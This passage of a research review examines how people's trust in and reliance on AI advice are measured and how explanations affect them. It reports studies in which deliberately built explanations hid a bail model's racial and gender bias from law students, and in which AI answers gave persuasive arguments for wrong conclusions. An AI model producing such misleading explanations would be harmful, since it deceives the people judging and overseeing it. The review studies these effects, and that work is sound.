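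| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

"Beneficial overreliance" is a confusing name for a person who takes good advice and corrects a mistake. Most researchers would call that appropriate reliance.

The formulas differ as well. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. For underreliance, they count wrong final answers despite right advice, and divide by the same total. The choice of formula makes a large difference for User B in the first history:

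| Formula | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by all wrong, or all right, recommendations | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |
| Use only the disagreements that fit Schemmer and colleagues' ratios | 2 of 22 (9%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Divide by all initial disagreements | 2 of 37 (5%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

The same person could score 13% under one paper's formula and 67% under another's, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that the second group was more suspicious of AI. Results from different studies can safely be compared only if the formulas match.

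Raees and Papangelis also found that researchers pay more attention to overreliance, which 13 of the 22 experiments report, than to underreliance, which eight report. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants or online workers, and seven used simulated AI advice. The measures may be sound, but researchers have seldom tested them with specialists using a real system in their own work.

### Judging the outcome or the strategy

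All these measures grade a decision by how it turned out. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call this outcome-graded reliance and object that people can't know the outcome when they decide. They imagine two loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, and the bank officer accepts both predictions. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the officer relied appropriately in the first case and overrelied in the second, though the officer had no way to tell the applications apart.

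Fok and Weld instead propose strategy-graded reliance. A person relies appropriately if they follow the AI when it is expected to do better than they would, and reject its advice otherwise. Someone who is right 60% of the time makes a sensible choice by following an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

Someone who knows only their own track record and the AI's should always defer to whichever is better, and so can never achieve complementary performance. More specific knowledge allows a better strategy. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who usually leave exposure to the camera but take over in snow, where they know it tends to fail. In the invented exam example, a lecturer who knows that predictions of a pass are nearly always right, while most warnings are wrong, could accept the pass predictions and investigate the warnings.

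Grading reliance by outcomes can give the best available strategy the worst possible score. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, a person alone would be right in 60, and nobody can tell in advance which cases the AI will get wrong. The person's best strategy is to follow the AI every time, but they will then follow all ten wrong recommendations and score 100% on overreliance. In the hotel review experiment, people's first answers were right about 55% of the time and the AI's advice 50%, so keeping the first answer was, on average, slightly better than switching. Some of the measured underreliance may therefore have been reasonable.

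When a task has many possible answers, even perfect outcome-graded reliance does not guarantee good decisions. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right 10% of the time, but its explanations let both recognise exactly when it is right. Both rely on it almost perfectly, but they still have to sort the other 90% of the images themselves, so Avery scores 82% and Blake 55%.

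Strategy grading is fairer to the user but harder to apply, because researchers must estimate how well the person and the AI would each do on each kind of case. Fok and Weld suggest that researchers could also drop the term "appropriate reliance" and judge the pair by its overall performance. Employers care most about that performance, but as the derivation showed, overall accuracy can rise just because people defer more.

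### Too much reliance, or the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, keep performance as the standard but also identify what went wrong. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. A person overrelies if this level is higher than that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information, and underrelies if it is lower, so one unlucky decision no longer counts as overreliance.

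The method compares four scores, which can be measured in accuracy, money or any other payoff:

- The baseline, *R₀*, is the better of two fixed policies: always following the AI or always following the person's own first answers.
- The benchmark, *R*, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and chooses between the answers as well as that information allows.
- The restricted benchmark, *Rₘ*, is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
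- The observed score, *B*, is what the real person achieved.

Guo and colleagues then split the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In User B's first history, User B alone would get 82 cases right and the AI 75, so the baseline is 82. Both are wrong in three cases, so someone who always chose the right answer when they disagreed would score 97, a gain of 15. User B switched to the AI's answer seven times and would have scored 89 if every switch had been correct, but two were mistakes, so the actual score was 85. Reliance loss is therefore 8 ÷ 15, or 53%, and discrimination loss is 4 ÷ 15, or 27%. User B obtained the remaining 20% of the possible gain and lost most of the rest by switching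 too seldom.

This distinction changed how a well-known experiment was interpreted. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions, and suspected that the explanations had led people to overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part of the experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. People followed the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. If so, making people trust the AI less would have reduced the loss only slightly, and they needed help working out which answers to accept.

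That conclusion depends on the benchmark. When every case is different, as with test questions, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues used an upper estimate that in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know the outcomes, which can make bad luck look like poor discrimination. They report that a more cautious estimate, based on groups of similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

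They also reanalysed the 2019 experiment in which Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan counted how often people followed an AI's predictions. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the experiment could not fairly test whether explanations produce complementary performance. In a third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, asking people to give their own answer first brought them closer to the ideal level of reliance. But it slightly increased discrimination loss, so people followed the AI about as often as they should have but were no better at choosing when to follow it.

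### When the advice is not a single answer

Guo and colleagues' method, like most of the other measures, treats each decision as a choice between two answers. Advice from a language model often doesn't fit that format. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may argue for both options without recommending either. A user may accept its argument but reject its conclusion, or the reverse, and it isn't clear whether either should count as reliance. In a long conversation the model may also influence how the user frames the question, so there may be no independent first answer to compare with the final one.

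Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several replacements. For writing, researchers could measure how much of the model's text the user keeps in the final version. For factual questions, they could plant errors and see whether people check the answers or follow the mistakes. Like agreement and switch rates, these measures record behaviour, and with planted errors researchers still know the right answer.

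For questions with no agreed right answer, such as career advice, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring reliance by what happens to the user afterwards. They would count a user as overreliant if they relied on the model and did not get the outcome they wanted. This definition is open to the objection Fok and Weld raise about loans. Someone who takes the model's sensible advice to accept a job, then loses the job when the company fails a month later, would count as having overrelied.

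## How explanations raise trust, with or without good reason

On average, people report slightly more trust in an AI system when it comes with explanations. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means the two share roughly 4% of their variance. In an experiment where half the people see explanations and half do not, a correlation of this size means that a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who did not about 61% of the time. If explanations made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

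Individual studies vary a great deal around that average. Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of the variation to real differences between the studies and the rest to chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation ranges from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting.

The pooled figure is also less reliable than 90 studies would suggest. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they count 30 studies that measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how these yielded correlations. They also combine "trust enforcement", which is showing people selected information to make them trust a system, with "trust empowerment", which is giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. So we cannot tell from the correlation how much of the extra trust was deserved.

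Because the correlation is so small, most trust must come from something other than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a 2019 project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents valued the detailed account of the calculation, but they trusted the tool mainly because they believed that researchers, not a company, had made it.

### The feeling of understanding

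An explanation can raise trust by making people feel that they understand a system, whether or not they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how 48 things such as zips and can openers work. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called people's tendency to overestimate their understanding the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

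One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. People who can name a system's parts also tend to assume they know how the parts work together. Highlighting features encourages this mistake because it shows which facts are behind a prediction but not how they interact.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion among users of explainable AI. They asked 107 online workers to imagine that they were private lenders and gave them a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of default. At first the workers saw only the estimates. Then colours showed how far each fact about the borrower had pushed the estimate up or down. The colours came from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction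 among the facts that went into it. The workers next described in writing how the AI made its predictions, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and learned their scores. After each stage they rated their own understanding:

| Stage | Average rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Saw the estimates alone | 4.33 |
| Saw the explanations | 4.75 |
| Described how the AI worked | 4.61 |
| Answered the eight questions | 4.63 |
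| Learned their scores | 3.64 |

On average, the workers answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. A researcher who had stopped after the second stage would have reported that the explanations improved understanding. By the end, the workers rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so the experiment does not show how much people learned from them. Some workers may also have lowered their self-ratings because they were disappointed with their scores. But in a second group of 40 people, supervised by a moderator, self-ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had to put their understanding into words. This group had spent nearly ten minutes exploring the explanations, while the online workers had spent less than four. An officer using a dashboard of dropout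 warnings is probably closer to the online workers, and does not have to explain in writing how the system works.

Chromik and colleagues measured felt understanding, not trust. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) links the two, naming the illusion as a main reason people misjudge how far to trust an AI after seeing its output explained. The problem may extend to chatbots, since Aslanov's *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (2025) reports that using ChatGPT magnifies the illusion.

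### Explanations with nothing in them

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when given a real reason (being in a rush), and 93% agreed when given an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third saw real explanations, which mentioned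 calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

| | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data (median) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Found the scope and content of the explanations just right (median) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

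The placebo explanation satisfied people about as well as the real one. Eight of the ten people who saw the placebo agreed that they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten who saw real explanations, although four of those six agreed strongly. The two groups' median answers differed on only two of the eight questions about trust and understanding: whether people trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, and whether the explanations had made it easier to understand how the algorithm worked. The median on both was 5 for the real explanation and 4 for the placebo.

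The study had only ten people per group, all 30 had a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues ran no statistical tests. The placebo also contained a promise that users would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and all four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result. They may have responded to the promise rather than to the mere presence of an explanation. Eiband and colleagues' proposal to compare real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation is still useful, because without a placebo a researcher can't tell whether the content had any effect.

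Other experiments suggest that people do pay some attention to the content of explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had made its prediction. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and people leaned towards their own intuition. Bogus explanations may have reduced reliance because a stated reason gives people something to disagree with.

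### Easy reading and familiar reasons

People can often tell which explanations they have understood. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants best understood the stated content of the explanations they found easy. But people also read more into an intelligible explanation than it contains. An officer who reads that unpaid fees raised one student's risk may conclude, without support from the explanation, that fees matter equally for every student or that paying them would keep this student at university.

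It is less clear that ease alone makes people trust a system. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to predict the output of a model that used few features, but were no more willing to follow its predictions.

Reasons that match what the user already thinks seem to matter more. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) varied whether the explanations in an image-classification task made sense to a human. This changed how accurate people thought the system was, regardless of its actual accuracy while they used it. When the explanations made little human sense, people significantly underestimated the system's accuracy. So people may trust a system too little when it makes good predictions from unexpected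 patterns, and too much when it gives the reasons they expect.

People may also read explanations selectively. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that a user whose intuition agrees with the AI may study the supporting reasons closely and dismiss the caveats. If so, caveats will have the least effect on people who are already convinced.

### When more explanation lowers trust

Students in large online courses often grade one another's essays, and an algorithm can adjust the results for harsh, lenient or careless graders. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), used this setup to test how much explanation students want. He randomly assigned 103 students to one of three versions of their grade page. The first showed only the grade. The second also explained that an algorithm had adjusted the grade for bias and accuracy. The third added the original peer grades and how the algorithm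 had changed them.

Each student had also graded their own essay. Kizilcec counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the student's own. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What the page showed | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

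Explaining the procedure closed the gap in trust between disappointed students and the rest, but the extra data reopened it. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of explanation made no significant difference. Kizilcec suggests that the extra data either confused the disappointed students or drew their attention back to the grade.

His trust score averages four questions, one of which asks how well students understand how their grade is computed. Part of the change in "trust" may therefore be a change in how well students felt they understood the grading. The explanation also gave students some reason to trust the procedure, since it told them that the algorithm corrected for harsh graders.

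Kizilcec doesn't report whether the students' final grades were accurate, so readers can't tell which group's level of trust was most appropriate. Earlier research found that adjustments of this kind made peer grades about 30% more accurate. If that held here, the disappointed students who saw the most information may have trusted the system too little. A designer who wanted only to raise trust would show the procedure and hide the original grades, which students would need to challenge the result.

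*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a later survey of user studies, reports that a moderate level of detail can help people understand an AI. Letting them explore explanations interactively had mixed results.

### Data scientists who believed the charts

Technical training doesn't reliably keep people from trusting explanations too much. Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each used one of two tools that chart what a model has learned, either SHAP or one that displays a type of model simple enough to inspect directly.

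The researchers had planted six common faults in the exercise. In one, they had changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong. Another saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six faults but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

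Kaur and colleagues also gave participants the Jian trust questionnaire about the tool before and after the exercise. The average score rose only slightly, from 3.70 to 3.90. A manager could not have known from these scores that the participants had missed more than half the faults.

A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists tested whether the content of the charts mattered. About half saw the normal charts. For the rest, the researchers rearranged the labels so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the altered charts had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they were just as confident in the explanations, even though only the explanations had been changed. They were also just as inclined to think the model was ready to deploy. Only 18% of all participants gave the model a low rating for readiness, although more experienced data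 scientists were less likely to be misled.

### Explanations that hide a biased model

The data scientists' charts were misleading because researchers had mislabelled them. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed that an explanation can mislead people even when it predicts almost perfectly what the model will do.

Lakkaraju and Bastani used bail as their example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must wait in jail. They showed 47 law students a list of 37 facts about defendants and asked which a model should use to advise the judge. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender, and to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether they had ever failed to appear in court.

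The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored both of the facts that students wanted. It correctly predicted whether a released defendant would flee or commit another crime in 83% of court records that had not been used to build it.

Next they generated three explanations of this model, each a short set of if-then rules. One included race and gender. The other two left them out, and one of those added the facts that students had asked for. All three had high fidelity, the share of cases in which an explanation's rules give the same prediction as the model.

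Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and answered yes or no when asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Facts students wanted | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation that showed the bias | Shown | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
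| Explanation that hid the bias | Hidden | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation that hid the bias and added expected facts | Hidden | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation can match a model's predictions without mentioning the features the model uses, because facts about people are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple case. Suppose a permitted feature, *x₁*, always has the same value as a forbidden one, *x₂*, and the model predicts "yes" whenever *x₂* ≥ 0. The explanation "the model predicts 'yes' whenever *x₁* ≥ 0" matches every prediction, so its fidelity is 100%, although the model never uses *x₁*. Real features seldom match exactly, but a postcode, for example, can often stand in for race.

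The 41 students were divided among four versions, so each percentage comes from about ten people, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The gap between the versions that showed race and gender and the versions that hid them is much too large to be chance, and the reasons students gave for their answers were also mainly about race and gender. Students trusted the model when the bias was hidden, even though the researchers had told them that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

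The students paid attention to the explanations. They rejected the model when they could see its bias, and when they couldn't, they mistakenly believed what they had read. They all judged the same model, so the differences in trust came from the explanations. Anyone who used trust to choose between the three explanations would have picked the one that hid the bias and added facts the model ignored, and ranked the one that revealed the bias last. A good explanation of a bad model should produce low trust, so a trust score is evidence of an explanation's quality only if the researcher already knows how much trust the system deserves.

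Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations to mislead, so their experiment does not show how often ordinary tools produce misleading explanations by accident. But a tool that optimizes only for high fidelity does nothing to avoid them. Letting people ask questions may help. When six other students could explore how the model treated different groups, such as defendants of different races, only one trusted it.

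*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a larger and more recent experiment, gave 205 people an AI's answers, each with a written explanation. Some of the explanations were persuasive arguments for wrong answers, and people reported nearly as much trust in those answers as in right answers with honest explanations. Most based their trust on the explanation rather than the facts or their view of the AI. The misleading explanations were most persuasive when they read like an expert's, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning typical of the field. They were less persuasive in mathematics and law than in medicine and business, and less persuasive to older and more educated people, who drew more on their own knowledge. Trust gradually fell when people repeatedly caught misleading explanations, and recovered after a run of honest ones.

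## Whether people who report more trust rely more

Raising trust can improve decisions only if it changes what people do with a system's advice. People who report more trust do tend to rely more, but the tendency is weak. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments on automation in *The relationship of trust and dependence* ("dependence" is their word for reliance) and found a low average correlation between the two across people. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that increasing it raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. A company that improved its software and tracked only trust scores could therefore overestimate how much its users had changed their behaviour.

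The figures behind the review appear in Patton's dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023). It lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance from ten papers published between 1992 and 2022. The correlations average 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Of two people chosen at random, the one who reports more trust will rely more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

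Eight of the 25 correlations are negative. The lowest, −0.23, comes from an experiment with 18 people. The highest, 0.71, comes from one with six people, too few to distinguish a strong link from none. Some papers contribute several correlations that appear to come from the same participants, so the 25 correlations are probably not all independent.

Trust had a somewhat clearer link with how much people checked the automation. Those who trusted it more spent less time looking at it, with an average correlation of −0.31, although this figure comes from only 41 people.

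### Trust and reliance in the dropout task

Most of those experiments concerned older kinds of automation. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice. They reused the student-dropout task from their 2025 experiment, again with an AI that was right about 11 of 15 students. Of the 298 people who completed the study, 152 saw the AI's prediction at once and 146 gave their own answer first. About half of each group also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts most in line with the prediction. Participants learned how well they had done only after filling in a shortened version of the Human-Computer Trust scale.

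People agreed with the AI 73% of the time. Those who gave a first answer switched in 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Reported trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35) and the switch rate (0.09 to 0.39), so the link is probably real but not strong. Researchers usually expect two measures of the same thing to correlate at at least 0.50 or 0.70. Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are related but distinct, and that researchers should measure both.

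The workflow affected behaviour more clearly than it affected trust. People in the two-step group were more likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions, with odds about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step group. Yet the workflow had no overall effect on reported trust. Its effect depended on whether people saw explanations:

| Average reported trust, from 1 to 5 | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
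| No explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

These explanations raised trust when tested in two steps and lowered it when tested in one, but they had no significant effect on overreliance, so neither trust result would justify inferring a change in behaviour. Similarly, people who said they knew enough about university study to do the task trusted the AI more than others did, but relied on it no more.

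The increase in overreliance is surprising because *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that asking people for a first answer reduced overreliance, compared with showing advice and an explanation at once. The increase also fits poorly with the 2025 dropout experiment, in which people who spent longer on a first answer were less likely to abandon it. The AI was wrong about only four students, so the new result depends heavily on how people reacted to those four records.

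### Trusting more and checking less

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found a stronger link between reported trust and reliance. They asked 208 people to judge an AI that checked factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. For each of eight claims, people saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open the two documents it had used. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong about half the claims. People used its verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

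People who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to use its verdicts (correlation 0.43) and to say that a decision rested on its explanation (0.26), and less likely to say that it rested on the documents given as evidence (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An explanation may therefore raise trust and agreement partly by making people feel that they don't need to check.

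This correlation may be higher than the one in the dropout task partly because the questionnaire covered people's intentions as well as their beliefs about the AI. In Ajzen and Fishbein's theory, intentions are closer to behaviour than attitudes are. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that includes the same experiment, calls the score "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

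The paper and the thesis also report three correlations that cannot be right. They give the correlation between trust and following the AI as 0.43 overall, but as −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within the three explanation groups. Negative correlations within the groups could combine into a positive one only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and reliance, and they did not. The three negative figures average −0.29, which is exactly the overall correlation between trust and use of the documents, so they probably belong to that comparison. If so, the overall figure of 0.43 is unaffected.

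### When behaviour changes and trust does not

Trust and reliance may move together when a system improves, even if the correlation between them across people is low. According to Patton, experiments before 2023 that varied reliability usually found that they did. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) found an exception. Online workers judged whether images contained more blue or orange squares, which was hard because the ratio was 51 to 49. After each answer, an automated aid gave its own, and the workers could switch. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose steadily from 50% to 100% for one group and fell steadily for the other.

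Every ten images, people rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves. Neither rating changed significantly in either group. But switching rose in the group whose aid improved and fell in the group whose aid got worse. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant alone. Holland and colleagues analysed only 80 of the 139 people they recruited, after excluding those whose first answers were too inaccurate.

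People may have relied more on the more reliable aid without noticing that it was more reliable. An unreliable aid often contradicts answers that a person has good grounds for, while a reliable one mostly contradicts mistakes. Someone who switches to the aid's answer only when unsure will therefore switch more often with the reliable aid, even if their opinion of it never changes. Holland and colleagues did not test this.

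Military aviators behaved differently, but their trust was no better a guide to how much they relied on automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 US Army aviators four simulated tasks to manage at once, including tracking a target and handling communications. The aviators could switch on automation for any task at any time, and the system sometimes prompted them to. They used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable.

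The aviators' general tendency to trust technology did not predict how much they used the automation, and neither did their answers to the Jian scale after each trial. The kind of task and their workload did predict it. Aviators were most likely to switch on automation unprompted for tasks that needed constant adjustment, and more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier. With only 17 people, however, Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a weak link. In a simple comparison across that many people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, nearly twice the correlation from the dropout task.

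### Why the link is weak

Trust is only half of the comparison that a person makes before accepting advice. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray argued that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in doing the job themselves. Suppose that two student-support officers rate both on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Trust in the system | Confidence in own judgement | Likely choice |
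|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced officer | 6 | 7 | Keeps own answer |
| New officer | 4 | 2 | Follows the system |

The experienced officer trusts the system more but relies on it less. Patton tested the idea with simulated warehouse work and a task in which people looked for hostile ships. People used automation more when they had more trust in it and less confidence in themselves. A trust questionnaire that omits self-confidence therefore misses part of what drives reliance. Victor Riley found in a 1995 study that people's self-confidence influenced their use of automation but did not accurately reflect their skill.

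Workload can also make people behave differently from what their trust would suggest. Patton's review includes a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people under heavier workload trusted the automation less but also spent less time looking at it. Distrust alone should have made them watch it more closely, but they had less attention to spare. An officer with an hour to deal with forty dropout warnings may likewise accept predictions without trusting them, because they have too little attention to spare for checking.

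People can also agree with a system without being influenced by it. Suppose two officers each judge 15 students. The first officer's initial answers match the AI's in 12 cases, and the officer never switches in the other three, for an agreement rate of 80%. The second officer's initial answers match in eight cases, and the officer switches to the AI's answer in three of the other seven, for an agreement rate of 73%. The first officer agrees with the AI more often but never changes an answer to follow it. Such matches may also affect trust. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it aligns with them, without properly assessing its advice.

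A single trust score also represents many separate decisions. Someone in the dropout task might have followed the AI's advice on students with poor grades but ignored it on students with debts.

### Could better measurement reveal a stronger link?

Defenders of trust questionnaires can reply that measurement error makes any correlation look smaller than it is. A person who repeated the dropout task with 15 other students would not get exactly the same agreement rate, and might not give the same answers about trust. Statisticians correct for such random error as follows:

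corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of behavioural measure)

Reliability here means how consistent a measure is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.9 and the agreement rate's is 0.5, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.37. For the corrected correlation to reach 0.70, the agreement rate would need a reliability of only about 0.14, so nearly all the variation between people's agreement rates would have to be noise. Measurement error probably makes the link between reported trust and reliance look weaker than it is, but it is unlikely to be hiding a strong one.

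Timing matters more. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people how much they trusted an AI after every decision, and compared the answer with what they did on the next one. Some of their participants were doctors, who each diagnosed 30 written cases. They gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, made a final choice and learned the right answer. The AI was right about 71% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason looked at cases where the doctor and the AI first disagreed:

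| | At one extreme of trust | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI diagnoses that doctors accepted | 26% when trust was high | 8% |
| Right AI diagnoses that doctors rejected | 68% when trust was low | 40% |

These large differences are good evidence that trust at a given moment is related to what people do next, but they do not show that trust alone was responsible. The doctors had just seen whether the AI was right, so their ratings may partly have reflected its recent successes and failures, which could affect behaviour directly.

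Feedback may explain why frequent questions about trust revealed a link with reliance here but not in the experiment with coloured squares, where people never learned the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback directly in experiments on science, logic and probability questions. People discussed five of the questions with a language model that researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without feedback, the model that had been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had been wrong 48%, with no reliable difference between them. An officer who learns only years later whether a student graduated is more like the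 people without feedback.

A different reply is that trust may be more closely related to reliance when people have more freedom to choose whether to use a system. Patton notes that Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed this in 2015. It is plausible, since an employee who must use a program will use it whether or not they trust it. But the aviators could choose freely, and their trust did not predict their choices.

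Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, also made using the AI voluntary, and added a financial stake. They trained 360 people on five mushrooms with explanations of an AI's predictions, which people generally found satisfying. For each of 20 new mushrooms, people could then decide for themselves whether it was edible or poisonous, or leave the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. A right answer earned 15 points and a wrong one lost 10 or 25, depending on the group. The points affected people's pay.

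Although 89% of people said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms, they made 65% of the decisions themselves. They got 45% of those wrong, while the AI was wrong in about 20% of the cases they gave it. At those error rates, someone facing the larger penalty would lose about 3 points per mushroom by deciding alone and gain about 7 by delegating.

By the end, people tended to say they trusted the AI, even though they had mostly declined to use it. After controlling for explanation type and penalty size, how often a person delegated accounted for only about 1% of the remaining variation in final trust. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues suggest that trust rose because people noticed how accurate the AI was.

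Neither experiment rules out a larger role for trust outside the laboratory. All the participants had already agreed to use the system, whereas a person who distrusts a real program may never open it. Trust could mainly affect whether people use a program at all, which these experiments do not measure.

### Following more advice or better advice

Even a strong link between trust and reliance would not show that trusting people use advice well. The doctors who trusted the AI most accepted more of its wrong diagnoses, and those who trusted it least rejected more of its right ones. In the fact-checking task, where the AI was wrong half the time, the earlier formula implies that following its verdicts more often, whether right or wrong, would not improve accuracy. To learn whether trust helps, researchers have to compare trust with reliance separately for cases where the AI is right and cases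 where it is wrong.

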